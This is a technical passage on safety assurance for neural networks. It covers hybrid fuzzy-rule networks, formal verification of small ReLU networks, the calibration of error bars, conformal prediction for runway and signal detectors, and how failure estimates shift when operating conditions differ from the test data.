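To avoid the black-box problem, Kurd, Kelly and Austin of the York group favour "hybrid" networks, in which experts first write what they know as if-then rules and software converts the rules into units and weights. Training then refines the rules and may add new ones. Afterwards the software extracts the rules so that engineers can read them, look for hazards and correct them. In use, the network may adjust existing rules within set limits but may not add any. If those limits hold, the safety argument still applies after further learning, which Paven's guidelines did not allow for.

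Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, develop a particular network of this kind, the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN). Its basis is the fuzzy self-organising map, a network whose units correspond to fuzzy rules. An ordinary rule either applies or does not, but a fuzzy rule can apply to a degree, so a compressor speed might count as 25% "medium" and 75% "high". In the usual form of such a network, the output is an average of the rules' outputs, weighted by how far each rule applies:

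y = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

where αᵢ is the degree to which rule i applies and sᵢ is the output it recommends.

A weighted average always lies within the range of the values it averages, so limits on the separate rules also limit the network's output. Suppose a network sets the angle of the vanes that guide air into a jet engine's compressor, with invented numbers. One rule gives 20° at medium speed, and hazard analysis allows learning to move this only between 15° and 25°. Another gives 5° at high speed, with limits of 0° and 8°. At the speed above, where the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the output is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 5 = 8.75°. However learning changes these two angles within their limits, the output at that speed will stay between 3.75° and 12.25°. If learning can also change what counts as "medium" and "high", the output will still stay between 0° and 25°. An engineer can check this argument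 by hand, which is rarely possible for an ordinary MLP. The developer must also ensure that at least one rule applies to every input, because the formula otherwise divides by zero.

This guarantee depends on someone knowing the safe limits. Developers who cannot write down the function they want may still know roughly where its output should lie, but this gets harder as the number of inputs grows. With four inputs and five fuzzy categories for each, a full set has 625 rules, and an engineer must be able to justify the limits for each one. The approach is infeasible for images, which have thousands of inputs.

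Kurd, Kelly and colleagues later acknowledged much of this themselves in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*. They say it is impractical for safety engineers to determine low-level limits when a controller has several inputs. They also note that SCANN's limits are fixed, so an unexpected change in the engine can make them invalid at once.

Kurd and colleagues give the example of a jet engine in an emergency. In normal operation the controller works to a turbine blade temperature of 813°C and a margin of 6.6% from surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can destroy the engine. To avoid a collision, the aircraft may need maximum thrust, and the corresponding figures are 1,730°C and 1%. Keeping to the normal limits could then contribute to a crash. They propose a system that assesses the risks in flight and works out new limits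 as conditions change. This seems sensible for the aircraft, but engineers can no longer inspect and approve the limits beforehand, which was the main attraction of SCANN. The new limits also depend on a model that predicts how the engine will behave, and Kurd and colleagues accept that a failure of this model could introduce new risks.

### Proving a property of an ordinary network

Analytical evidence can also come from proving something about an ordinary network. In *Safety critical neural networks*, Morgan and Austin (1995) identified the main obstacle as the lack of "rigid" methods for specifying networks, meaning methods not open to misinterpretation. They were tempted to believe that proving a network meets such a specification would be relatively easy. This optimism had some basis, because an MLP performs a fixed sequence of sums and simple functions, without the loops and memory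 that make ordinary programs hard to analyse.

In formal verification, the property usually has the form:

for every x in region R, the output f(x) lies in set S

For example, R might contain every situation with another vehicle on the car's right, and S every output except "move right". A test examines only finitely many points in R, whereas a proof covers all of them, including any an attacker might choose.

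A small network shows how such a proof works. It has two inputs and two hidden units of a type now common, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Let R contain all inputs with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and suppose safety requires y never to fall below −0.5. The simplest method carries the range of possible values through the network one step at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

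These limits are valid but too wide to prove the property. The calculation allows h₁ to be 0 while h₂ is 1. This can never happen, because h₁ is 0 only if both inputs are 0, and then h₂ is also 0. One remedy is to split the region and repeat the calculation on each part.

| Part of R | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ from 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| x₁ from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 |

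The output is at least −0.5 in both parts, which completes the proof. Splitting on whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂ gives the exact answer. If it is, then y = 2x₂, and otherwise y = x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative, so y is never below 0. The same analysis can disprove a property. If safety required y to stay below 1.5, the input x₁ = x₂ = 1 would be a counterexample, since it gives y = 2.

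The exact method treats each hidden unit as either on or off, so the network is a linear function for each combination of states. With n units there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verification tools avoid checking most of these individually. Many units stay on or stay off throughout R, so the tools need to consider only one state for each, and tighter bounds settle many of the remaining combinations together. However, no known method is fast for every network, so a tool may run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

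Some useful properties concern the direction of an effect rather than a fixed limit. Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024) address partial monotonicity, the requirement that the output move in only one direction as certain inputs increase and the others stay the same. For example, an estimate of the risk that a vessel will rupture should never fall as the pressure rises. In the small network above, y changes at a rate of 1 or 2 as x₂ increases and at a rate of 0 or 1 as x₁ increases, so it never falls as either input increases. Polo-Molina and colleagues work on certifying trained networks without requiring a special design. Monotonicity suits safety cases because engineers often know which way an effect should go even when they don't know how large it should be.

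### What verification tools can handle

The best-known early results came from aircraft collision avoidance, which *Static Analysis of Neural Networks*, a set of course slides by Urban, lists among the safety-critical uses of networks. The networks compressed a large table of recommended manoeuvres so that it would fit in an aircraft's computer. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University applied a tool called Reluplex to 45 of these networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. One property they checked was that a network should not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the proofs took hours.

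These networks were unusually good candidates for proof because they had only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and they approximated a table that engineers already had. Because that table exists, Paven's argument that there is nothing exact to compare a network with does not apply to them.

Tools have since become much faster. An annual competition, held since 2020, tests them on a common set of networks and properties, usually with a limit of a few minutes per property. By 2022 its networks ranged from the collision-avoidance ones to an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and later rounds added object detectors and feedback controllers.

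The properties for the largest network concerned changes to the pixels of particular images, so that result is not evidence that tools can now verify whatever a developer wants to know about an image classifier. A proof is much harder over a larger region of inputs, because more units could be either on or off. A tool may therefore succeed on a huge network over a tiny region but fail on a network of a few hundred units over the full operating range of a plant. A proof over the full operating range would often be more valuable for a safety case, even though the network is much smaller.

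Verification has a practical advantage over testing after a network is retrained. The count of failure-free tests has to start again, whereas a computer can attempt the same proof on the new weights without new labelled data. The proof may fail or take longer than before.

### Where proof falls short

A proof needs a specification, and nobody has a satisfactory one for perception. The obvious requirement for a pedestrian detector is that it outputs "pedestrian" for every image containing a pedestrian. R would then be the set of all such images, but there is no formula for that set, and a developer who had one could use it instead of the network.

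Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image with a known label and prove that the network's classification stays the same if every pixel changes by no more than a small amount. This rules out some alarming errors, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of slight camera noise, but only for images very close to the chosen ones. Suppose the proof allows each pixel's brightness to change by 2 levels out of 255. If the camera moves slightly and a sharp edge shifts by one pixel, some pixels may change by 100 levels, so the proof may not cover even the next frame of the same scene. Even with ten thousand such proofs, nearly all the images the camera will record would have no guarantee.

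Developers could respond by proving properties of the parts of a system that do have a specification. If one network estimates the distance to an obstacle and another sets the braking force, a tool may be able to prove that the second network brakes hard whenever the estimated distance is short. This proof is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. If the first network fails to detect the obstacle, the car will still hit it.

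*Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* (Hessami and Sutherland, 2019) reports that, given the state of the art, people considered it impossible to prove networks acceptably safe in critical applications. It lists the difficulty of showing how a network reaches its conclusions as one of the main problems. The claim of impossibility is too strong for a small controller with a clear limit on its output, but it is still fair for networks used in perception.

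The Aston and Lloyd's Register group replied that conventional software rarely has a full proof of correctness either. This is a good answer to anyone who demands complete proof only for networks, but it is less convincing against Kurd and Kelly, who asked for assurance comparable to that of conventional software and for arguments from analysis as well as from tests. A reviewer can read the line of a program that limits how far a valve opens and see that nothing bypasses it, without proving the rest of the program correct. An ordinary network has no such line, but formal verification can partly replace this kind of review by checking one property at a time.

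A proof can also be wrong, or prove the wrong property. Bertolino and Strigini stress that even a correct proof concerns an abstract object, such as a program on paper, and does not guarantee that a physical computer will meet its users' needs. Many proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but the chip that runs the network rounds its results. The proof tool may contain a bug, or the engineers may have left a hazard out of the specification. Claims based on proof are therefore still claims about probability, and an assessor can combine them with evidence from tests.

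### Combining a proof with tests

Suppose a tool has proved that a network behaves safely throughout a region V, and a share w of real demands falls in V. The failure probability is then

p = w × 0 + (1 − w) × p_U = (1 − w) p_U

where p_U is the failure probability on demands outside V. The proof takes care of the first term, and tests can put a limit on p_U. Zhao and colleagues' framework uses proofs in a related way, to support a belief about the network before testing begins.

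The share w usually has to come from records of operation. Imagine that a developer records 100,000 representative demands and finds 3,000 of them outside V. With 95% confidence, no more than about 3.1% of demands fall outside. People then work out the correct answers for those 3,000 demands, and the network gets all of them right, so p_U is below 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives

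p ≤ 0.031 × 10⁻³ = 3.1 × 10⁻⁵

with at least 90% confidence, since each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong. For a low-demand function, this is in the SIL 4 band.

To reach the same limit at 90% confidence by testing alone, the developer would need about 75,000 failure-free demands with known correct answers. The proof cuts the number of demands that need labelling by a factor of 25, but raises the number to record from 75,000 to 100,000. The method therefore helps most when demands are easy to record but their correct answers are hard to obtain, as is often the case with sensors on a working plant.

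The calculation treats the proof as certain. If there is a 1% chance that the proof is invalid, and nobody has tested the network inside V, then in the worst case the network fails on every demand there. The chance of failure on the next demand in V could therefore be as high as 1%, which is more than 300 times the limit above. A modest 3,000 test demands in V without a failure would lower this worst case to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Bertolino and Strigini recommend realistic tests even for software that is probably perfect, for the same reason. However, if the engineers overlooked a hazard when they wrote the specification, they may overlook it again when they decide what counts as a failure in the tests.

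When V has a simple description, such as limits on temperature and pressure, the developer may be able to avoid relying on the network outside it. A conventional program can check each input and, if it is outside V, hand control to a simpler system or shut the plant down. This resembles the evidence that Kurd and Kelly suggest for G4. In the example, the simpler system would handle about 3% of demands, and the safety case would need separate evidence for that system and for the switch. For a camera image, V would consist of small neighbourhoods around known examples. Almost every real input would fall outside V, so the fallback would be in control nearly all the time.

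## Whether a network's stated uncertainty can be trusted

Fischer calculates a failure probability from the network's own estimate of p(t|x). Testers who count failures and engineers who prove a limit on the output do not need that estimate. The first point of disagreement is therefore whether a network's estimate of its own errors is accurate enough for a safety case.

### Where the errors come from

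A target can differ from the prediction because of noise in the instrument that measured the target or in the sensors that supplied the inputs. The weights may also be wrong, since a limited training set leaves many sets of weights about equally plausible. The model itself may be wrong too, for instance if it omits an input that matters or assumes Gaussian noise when the real noise is skewed. More data will reduce the error in the weights but not the noise, and will help with a wrong model only if the developer notices the problem and changes the model.

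Fischer has a separate term for each of the first three sources. *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, a 1995 Aston conference paper by Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, mentions the possibility of a wrong model in a footnote and sets it aside. This is a serious gap for an assessor, because an error bar calculated from a wrong model does not show that the model is wrong.

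To estimate the effect of noisy inputs, Fischer follows a small input error through the network. For a single input whose noise has standard deviation σₓ, the result is

variance of the output ≈ (dy/dx)² σₓ²

Suppose the noise in a temperature sensor's readings has a standard deviation of 0.5°C. That noise adds a standard deviation of 0.005 to the network's output where the output changes by 0.01 per degree, and 0.1 where it changes by 0.2 per degree. The formula treats the network as a straight line across the range of the noise, so it is unreliable near a sharp bend. Fischer considers this approximation safe because the slope of a sigmoid is limited, but the formula's error depends on how quickly the slope changes.

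Developers who use this formula may count sensor noise twice. If the sensor was as noisy when they recorded the training data as it is in service, the scatter of the targets around the predictions already includes the effect of that noise. The separate term is useful when the sensor in service is noisier than the one that recorded the data.

### Learning the error bar from residuals

A simple way to make error bars is to train a second network. The developer takes the residual for each example, squares it, and trains the second network to predict the squared residual from the same inputs. Since a network trained on squared error estimates a conditional mean, the second network estimates the mean squared residual at each input. If the first network outputs f(x) and the true mean of the targets is m(x), that quantity is

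var(t|x) + [f(x) − m(x)]²

It therefore includes the first network's error as well as the noise. With Gaussian noise, a 95% error bar extends twice the square root of this quantity to either side of the prediction.

The method underestimates the noise if both networks learn from the same examples, because the first network will have fitted some of the noise and its residuals on the training set will be too small. Bishop and Qazaz, in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, illustrate this with a single mean fitted to N measurements. On average, the estimated variance is (N − 1)/N of the true variance. For a linear model with W weights, the factor is (N − W)/N.

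As a rough guide, an MLP with 73 weights and 365 training examples would underestimate the variance by 20% and the standard deviation by about 11%. In the worked failure calculation, this would lower the calculated chance of failure at a prediction of 1.3 from 1.35 × 10⁻³ to about 4 × 10⁻⁴. The developer can avoid most of this underestimate by taking the residuals from examples not used to train the first network.

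The bias can be much worse when a developer trains the prediction and the noise estimate together by maximum likelihood. If the fitted curve passes exactly through an example, the estimated noise there can shrink to zero. Bishop and Qazaz tested this on a one-input problem, a sine curve with noise that grew with distance from the centre. They generated 100 ten-point data sets, trained on each in turn and tested on the other 99. Maximum likelihood gave an average log likelihood of −17.1 per test point, even after they left out the most extreme values. A Bayesian version, which averages over the plausible weights of the prediction network before estimating the noise, scored −1.38.

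If the network's stated standard deviation is 1, a score of −1.38 corresponds to a target about one standard deviation from the prediction, and −17.1 to a target 5.7 standard deviations away, which should almost never occur. The experiment used only ten training points, so it exaggerates the problem for most applications. But developers of far larger networks still train predictions and uncertainties together in this way.

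Fischer also describes a method for dealing directly with sparse data. The developer removes one training example, retrains the network and records its error on that example. After repeating this for every example, the developer trains another network to predict the error from the input and its distance to the nearest training example. The idea is sensible, but with 10,000 examples it means training 10,000 networks, and the finished system has to store the whole training set to find the nearest example.

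### Bayesian error bars

A Bayesian method does not settle on one set of weights. It starts with a prior distribution over the weights, usually one that favours small values, and updates it with the training data. If the resulting distribution is roughly Gaussian, the variance of the target at input x is

σ²(x) = 1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g

Here 1/β is the variance of the noise. The vector g lists how much the output at x would change for a small change in each weight, and gᵀ is the same list written as a row. A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training error with respect to the weights, including the prior's penalty on large weights. Where A is large, the error rises steeply if the weights move, so the data have determined the weights well. The inverse, A⁻¹, measures how uncertain the weights remain. The second term therefore combines the uncertainty in the weights with how much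 each weight matters at x.

Fischer uses the inverse of the Hessian in his Bayesian formula, but for noisy inputs he tells the reader to use the Hessian itself. An assessor who followed this instruction would get error bars that widen as the training set grows.

Williams and colleagues explain the formula with a model that divides the input range into bins and gives each bin its own weight. Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The weight term in a bin with n examples is then 1/(1 + 100n), which gives these results:

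| Examples in the bin | Standard deviation from the weight | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.105 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.100 |

When n is large, the weight term is close to the noise variance divided by n, the usual formula for the variance of an average. Since n is proportional to the density of the training data, the weight term is inversely proportional to that density. Bayesian error bars therefore widen where data are sparse, as an assessor would want.

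Williams and colleagues prove part of this for a broader class of models, which includes RBF networks with fixed centres. They show that adding an example never increases the weight term, and that at any training example the term is smaller than the noise variance. The inverse relationship with density is approximate and holds only where data are plentiful. In one experiment they drew inputs from a density with two peaks and compared three models of this class with an MLP with two hidden units. The inverse of the weight term closely followed the density in all four, although the proofs do not cover MLPs.

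The result is less useful for safety than it sounds. Where data are plentiful, the noise dominates, so the density hardly affects the total uncertainty. In the table, the total standard deviation differs by only 5% between a bin with 10 examples and one with 1,000, and a single example shrinks it from about 1 to 0.14. Williams and colleagues warn that if nearly all the data lie in one region and a single example lies in another, a model that assumes the same noise everywhere will be highly confident around the isolated example. But one measurement cannot show how noisy that region is.

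Far from all the data, the width of the error bar depends on the prior, which the developer chose, and the error bar may be narrow. An RBF network's output far from its centres depends only on the constant term, so the formula includes only the uncertainty in that one weight, which the training data may have made small. An assessor can check for narrow error bars by calculating them at a few inputs well outside the training range.

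### Targets with several valid values

An error bar around a single prediction is the wrong description when an input has several valid answers, as with a robot arm that can reach a point with its elbow up or down. Bishop designed the mixture density network for such problems. It describes the target as a mixture of Gaussians:

p(t|x) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) φᵢ(t|x)

Each φᵢ is a Gaussian with centre μᵢ(x) and width σᵢ(x), and αᵢ(x) is its share of the total. An ordinary network takes x as input and outputs all these quantities. A softmax makes the shares sum to one, and an exponential keeps the widths positive. For one target and three Gaussians, the network needs nine outputs. Training minimises the negative logarithm of p(t|x), summed over the examples.

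The extra detail can greatly change a failure probability. Suppose that at some input 98% of targets lie near 1.0 and 2% lie near 1.7, each group with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the failure boundary is 1.6. The overall mean is 1.014 and the standard deviation is 0.11. An error bar of two standard deviations ends at 1.23, so the network would not flag the input, and a single Gaussian would give a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The true probability is almost 2%. A mixture density network could report this figure, since the probability of exceeding a boundary c is Σᵢ αᵢ Q((c − μᵢ)/σᵢ). But it would first have to learn the rarer group, and 50 training examples near that input would typically include just one from that group.

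Bishop demonstrated the method by inverting a simple curve. He generated 1,000 points from x = t + 0.3 sin(2πt), added uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, and trained networks to predict t from x. At x = 0.5 the curve has three solutions, near 0.21, 0.50 and 0.79. An ordinary network fitted the data very poorly, while the mixture density network produced a distribution with three peaks at that input.

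The three peaks that Bishop regards as correct are not quite right for the noise he used. The curve stays within 0.1 of x = 0.5 for every t between about 0.15 and 0.85, so the true distribution at that input is flat over that range. The three peaks are still a reasonable summary of the surrounding inputs, where the data do have gaps. But a flexible model can capture the general pattern and still get the probabilities at a particular input wrong. The tail of a mixture is also still Gaussian, so the method does not solve the problem of extreme errors.

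### How stated uncertainties fare when checked

The error bars in Questar did not hold on new data, and later networks have had similar problems. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell University found that the large image classifiers of the time were often overconfident, although smaller and older networks had been fairly well calibrated. They could remove most of the overconfidence by dividing the network's outputs, before the softmax, by a single number chosen on held-out data. Two years later Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on increasingly blurred or corrupted images. Calibration worsened as the corruption increased, and good calibration on ordinary images did not guarantee it on corrupted ones. Ensembles generally did best, but their calibration also worsened.

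An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, usually from different random starts. Its variance is the average of its members' predicted variances plus the variance of their predictions. Suppose five networks predict 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ensemble predicts 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so an error bar of two standard deviations reaches 1.65 and crosses a failure boundary of 1.6. The error bar of a single network that predicted 1.3 would reach only 1.5, and the input would not be flagged.

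Monte Carlo dropout approximates a Bayesian method with less computation. It runs one network many times, switching off randomly chosen hidden units each time, and measures how much the output varies. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* lists it alongside ensembles as a basis for monitors. However, agreement between several networks is weak evidence that they are right if they all learned from the same data. If no training example shows a broken sensor, they may all make the same mistake when a sensor breaks.

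*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* gives more recent figures for a corner-finding network trained on 10,093 runway images. On 1,261 validation images from the same collection, the version its developers studied most closely had an average error of 0.8 pixels and a typical stated standard deviation of about 1 pixel. The network was slightly overconfident, so the developers suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use.

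A 20% correction to the stated standard deviation greatly changes the expected frequency of large errors. If the errors are Gaussian and their true standard deviation is 1.2 times the stated one, an error bar of two stated standard deviations contains 90% of targets rather than 95%. Errors beyond three stated standard deviations in one direction are 4.6 times as common as the stated value implies, and errors beyond five are 54 times as common. The correction fixes this only if the errors are still Gaussian that far from the mean, and 1,261 images are too few to show that.

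Widening every error bar as a precaution can also make faults harder to detect. The landing system's monitor divides the inconsistency between the corner positions by the stated uncertainties and raises an alarm if the result is too large. Increasing the uncertainties by 20% would reduce that result and make the monitor less sensitive to faults. The paper recommends slight underconfidence to keep the monitor sensitive, but its own description of the test implies that underconfidence makes it less sensitive. A designer may therefore need a wide error bar to decide whether the aircraft is near a limit, and one that hasn't been widened to check for faults.

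These figures apply to images that resemble the training data. The developers expect calibration only where the network generalises well, and they warn that on unfamiliar images it may be highly confident and severely wrong. In one example the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The monitor can detect such an error because no possible aircraft position fits all the corners, but an error bar around the wrong corner would not reveal it.

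### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the main proposal for repairing unreliable error bars. It sets the width of the bar from errors that the developer has measured, and it does not assume that they are Gaussian. The usual "split" version has five steps:

1. Train the network on one part of the data.
2. Set aside n other examples, the calibration set, and do not use them to train or choose the network.
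3. Measure the absolute error of the prediction on each calibration example.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and find the one at position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable error rate. Call this error q.
5. For each new input, report an interval from q below the prediction to q above it.

Suppose nine calibration errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.31, and α is 0.2. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and q is 0.15. If the network predicts 1.3 for a new input, the interval runs from 1.15 to 1.45.

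The procedure works because, when the new error is ranked with the nine calibration errors, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest calibration error. In general, the interval contains the target with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any network, although a poor one will get very wide intervals.

The only assumption is that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this. The training data can come from a different distribution. For example, a developer can train a network on simulated images and calibrate it on real ones, and the guarantee will apply to real ones.

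This gives a much simpler bound than a Gaussian tail calculation. An undetected failure can occur only when the interval misses the target, so its probability is at most α. If only high values are dangerous, the developer can use signed errors and set only an upper limit, which will usually be tighter.

### A runway detector

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to two networks that draw a box around a runway in an image. A later stage of the landing system crops the image to this box and looks for the runway's corners, so the box should contain the whole runway. On the test images, both networks scored above 96% on the standard accuracy measure, which only requires the predicted box to overlap the true box enough. When the predicted box also had to contain the whole runway,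 the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%.

They then measured how far each edge of the box fell short and added a margin. To make the guarantee hold for all four edges together, they allowed each edge a quarter of the total error rate, which they set at 30%. Some margins were a fixed number of pixels, and others were proportional to the size of the box.

| Detector and type of margin | Boxes that contained the whole runway (target: 70%) | Average margin per side |
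|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

All four versions exceeded the target, probably because splitting the error rate between the edges is cautious. Adding the margins raised the score on the stricter measure to between 53% and 57%. The networks had trained only on synthetic images, while the test set also contained real ones, so the experiment illustrates well how to repair a network without retraining it.

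But the boxes cut off part of the runway nearly a quarter of the time, which is far too often for a safety requirement. Lowering the error rate requires wider margins, and boxes that are too large make the later stage less accurate. The guarantee also covers only boxes that the software has matched to a runway, so it does not apply when the detector misses the runway entirely.

The railway industry has tried the same approach. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) enlarged the boxes around signals in pictures from the driver's viewpoint to meet a chosen probability of success. They describe their data set as exploratory and the work as a first step.

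### Limits of the guarantee

The number of calibration examples limits how low the error rate α can be set. In the example with nine errors, setting α to 0.05 gives k = 10, but there is no tenth error, so a valid interval must be infinitely wide. A finite interval requires at least 1/α − 1 examples, or 9,999 for an error rate of 10⁻⁴. The runway detector divides the error rate between four edges, so it would need 39,999. Even if Zouzou and colleagues had calibrated it on all 2,315 of their test images, they could not have set the error rate below about 0.17% with finite intervals.

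With the minimum number of examples, q is the largest error in the calibration set, so the interval will often be too wide to be useful. The guarantee is also only an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A developer who uses 9,999 examples to aim for a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ has a 37% chance of getting an interval that misses more often. Although conformal prediction avoids the Gaussian assumption, 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 10⁻⁴ still requires 29,956 examples, as many as a failure-free test would need to support the same figure.

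Coverage is also an average over inputs. An interval with 90% coverage overall might contain 95% of targets by day and only 45% by night, if a tenth of the inputs come at night. This matters most for dangerous states, because they are rare. In the worked example of the failure calculation, 0.33% of inputs had a target beyond the boundary. The network could miss 30% of those inputs and still have an error rate of 10⁻³ over all inputs.

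Developers can reduce this problem by dividing each error by the network's own stated standard deviation before sorting the errors. The intervals then widen where the network is less certain, and the overall guarantee holds even if the stated values are poor. Zouzou and colleagues recommend such a combination, applying conformal prediction to the output of an ensemble or a Bayesian model. But the guarantee is still an average, so a developer who needs one for dangerous states has to calibrate on those states alone, which requires enough recorded examples of them.

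Finally, the guarantee fails if the data in operation differ from the calibration data, and the miss rate grows by a larger factor when the guarantee is stricter. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and become 50% larger after the developer has set the margins. An interval that used to miss 1% of targets will miss 8.6%, and one that used to miss 1 in 10,000 will miss almost 1 in 100. Some variants of the method tolerate a limited change, but the developer has to know how large the change could be.

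### What would justify an error bar in a safety case

Using a network's error bars is easiest to justify when the safety case does not depend on their accuracy. The designer can make the system shut down or call a person whenever the error bar crosses the boundary. Testers can then run the whole system, including this trigger, and count the dangerous cases it fails to flag. Error bars that are too narrow will raise that count. The failure rate that testers can claim depends on the number of tests, not on an assumed Gaussian tail.

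A safety case that takes its failure probability from the network's error bars needs stronger evidence than a good overall calibration curve, which mostly reflects ordinary errors. The developer should state the exact claim, such as "the true value exceeds the upper limit on at most one input in a thousand", and check it against measured targets that were not used in training, model selection or recalibration. If the true value never exceeds the limit in 2,995 independent cases, the developer can make that claim at 95% confidence.

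If the network has to detect dangerous states, the developer needs a separate result for those states. Showing with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than 1% of them takes 299 dangerous cases with no misses. At the rate in the worked example, the developer would have to record about 90,000 inputs to find that many. A test rig could produce them faster, but the developer would have to show that the failures it produces resemble real ones.

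For probabilities much smaller than the data can test, the developer needs an independent reason to believe the assumed shape of the tail. Physics sometimes provides one. For instance, the pressure in a vessel may have a maximum rate of rise, which limits how far the true value can move between two readings. Without such a reason, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁵ results mainly from the choice of a Gaussian. In his revised guidelines, Fischer sensibly asks developers to justify how they compute error bars, but even the best-justified method cannot provide evidence about errors that nobody has observed.

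## Whether the test data represent operation

Paven averages over recorded inputs, Fischer averages over simulated ones, and a tester counts failures on sampled demands. Each obtains a failure rate for one mixture of inputs. If the plant or the hospital supplies a different mixture, the failure rate changes even though the network's weights stay the same. Conformal prediction also depends on this match between data and use, an assumption called exchangeability.

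### Failure rates by kind of input

Divide the demands on a system into kinds, such as weather conditions for a camera. The overall failure probability is then

P = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of demands of kind i in operation and pᵢ is the chance of failure on a demand of that kind. The shares wᵢ are a coarse version of the operational profile. If the test set has different shares vᵢ, the test estimates Σᵢ vᵢ pᵢ instead.

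The numbers below are invented for an example in which a camera system has to detect obstacles in front of a driverless shuttle. Each obstacle is one demand.

| Kind of demand | Share of test set | Share in use | Failure probability | Contribution in test | Contribution in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 80% | 10⁻⁶ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Rain | 9.99% | 18% | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
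| Low sun in the lens | 0.01% | 2% | 0.05 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Total | | | | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

A tester who runs 29,956 demands from this test set has an 81% chance of seeing no failures. The tester would then claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁴, which meets SIL 4. In use, the system fails about once in 1,000 demands, which is 145 times as often as in the test and just misses SIL 3. Low sun causes 99.7% of these failures.

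Testing more demands from the same source would not correct the claim. The estimate would converge on 6.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is correct for the test set but not for the shuttle. Reporting results separately for each kind of demand would help, because the test contains only about three demands with low sun, and three successes rule out only failure probabilities above 63%. But the tester would first have to recognize low sun as a separate kind.

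Paven distinguishes two ways in which data can represent a system. The data can cover every relevant region of the input space, or they can do so in the natural proportions. For coverage, engineers can list the ways the equipment might fail and look for data on each, although Paven accepts that nobody can generally ensure that every failure mode appears in the data. He thinks matching the natural proportions is probably harder still, and that the best anyone can do is design the data collection to make the sample as representative as possible.

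Some checks only require the test data to cover the range of inputs met in operation. To test whether the error bars stay within the specified widths, Paven generates extra inputs around each recorded one by adding random offsets of about half the typical spacing between neighbouring points. He prefers this to drawing inputs from a model of p(x), which would rarely sample the sparse regions where error bars are widest. Estimating a failure probability also requires the inputs to occur in the same proportions as in operation.

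### Correcting for a known shift

If the developer knows how the proportions differ, there is a correction, which Paven mentions in a footnote. Each test result receives a weight equal to the ratio of the two densities at that input:

P ≈ (1/N) Σₙ fₙ p_use(xₙ) / p_test(xₙ)

Here fₙ is 1 if the network failed on test input n and 0 if it succeeded. If inputs are grouped into kinds instead of described by densities, each input of kind i has weight wᵢ/vᵢ. In the shuttle example, a demand in clear weather has a weight of about 0.9, one in rain 1.8, and one with low sun 200. The correction for class proportions in the tumour example works the same way, but uses ratios of class shares instead of ratios of input densities.

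The corrected estimate is right on average but can be almost useless in a single test. With three low-sun demands and a failure probability of 0.05, there is an 86% chance that all three succeed and add nothing to the estimate. If one fails, it adds 200/29,956, or 6.7 × 10⁻³, nearly seven times the true rate. The remedy is to collect more low-sun demands, and about 1,200 without a failure would limit their contribution to 5 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence.

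For kinds of input that the test set lacks entirely, the correction fails. The test density is zero, so the ratio is undefined, and there is no test result to multiply by it. If such inputs make up a share u of operation, the most that anyone can say is

P ≤ (1 − u) P_covered + u

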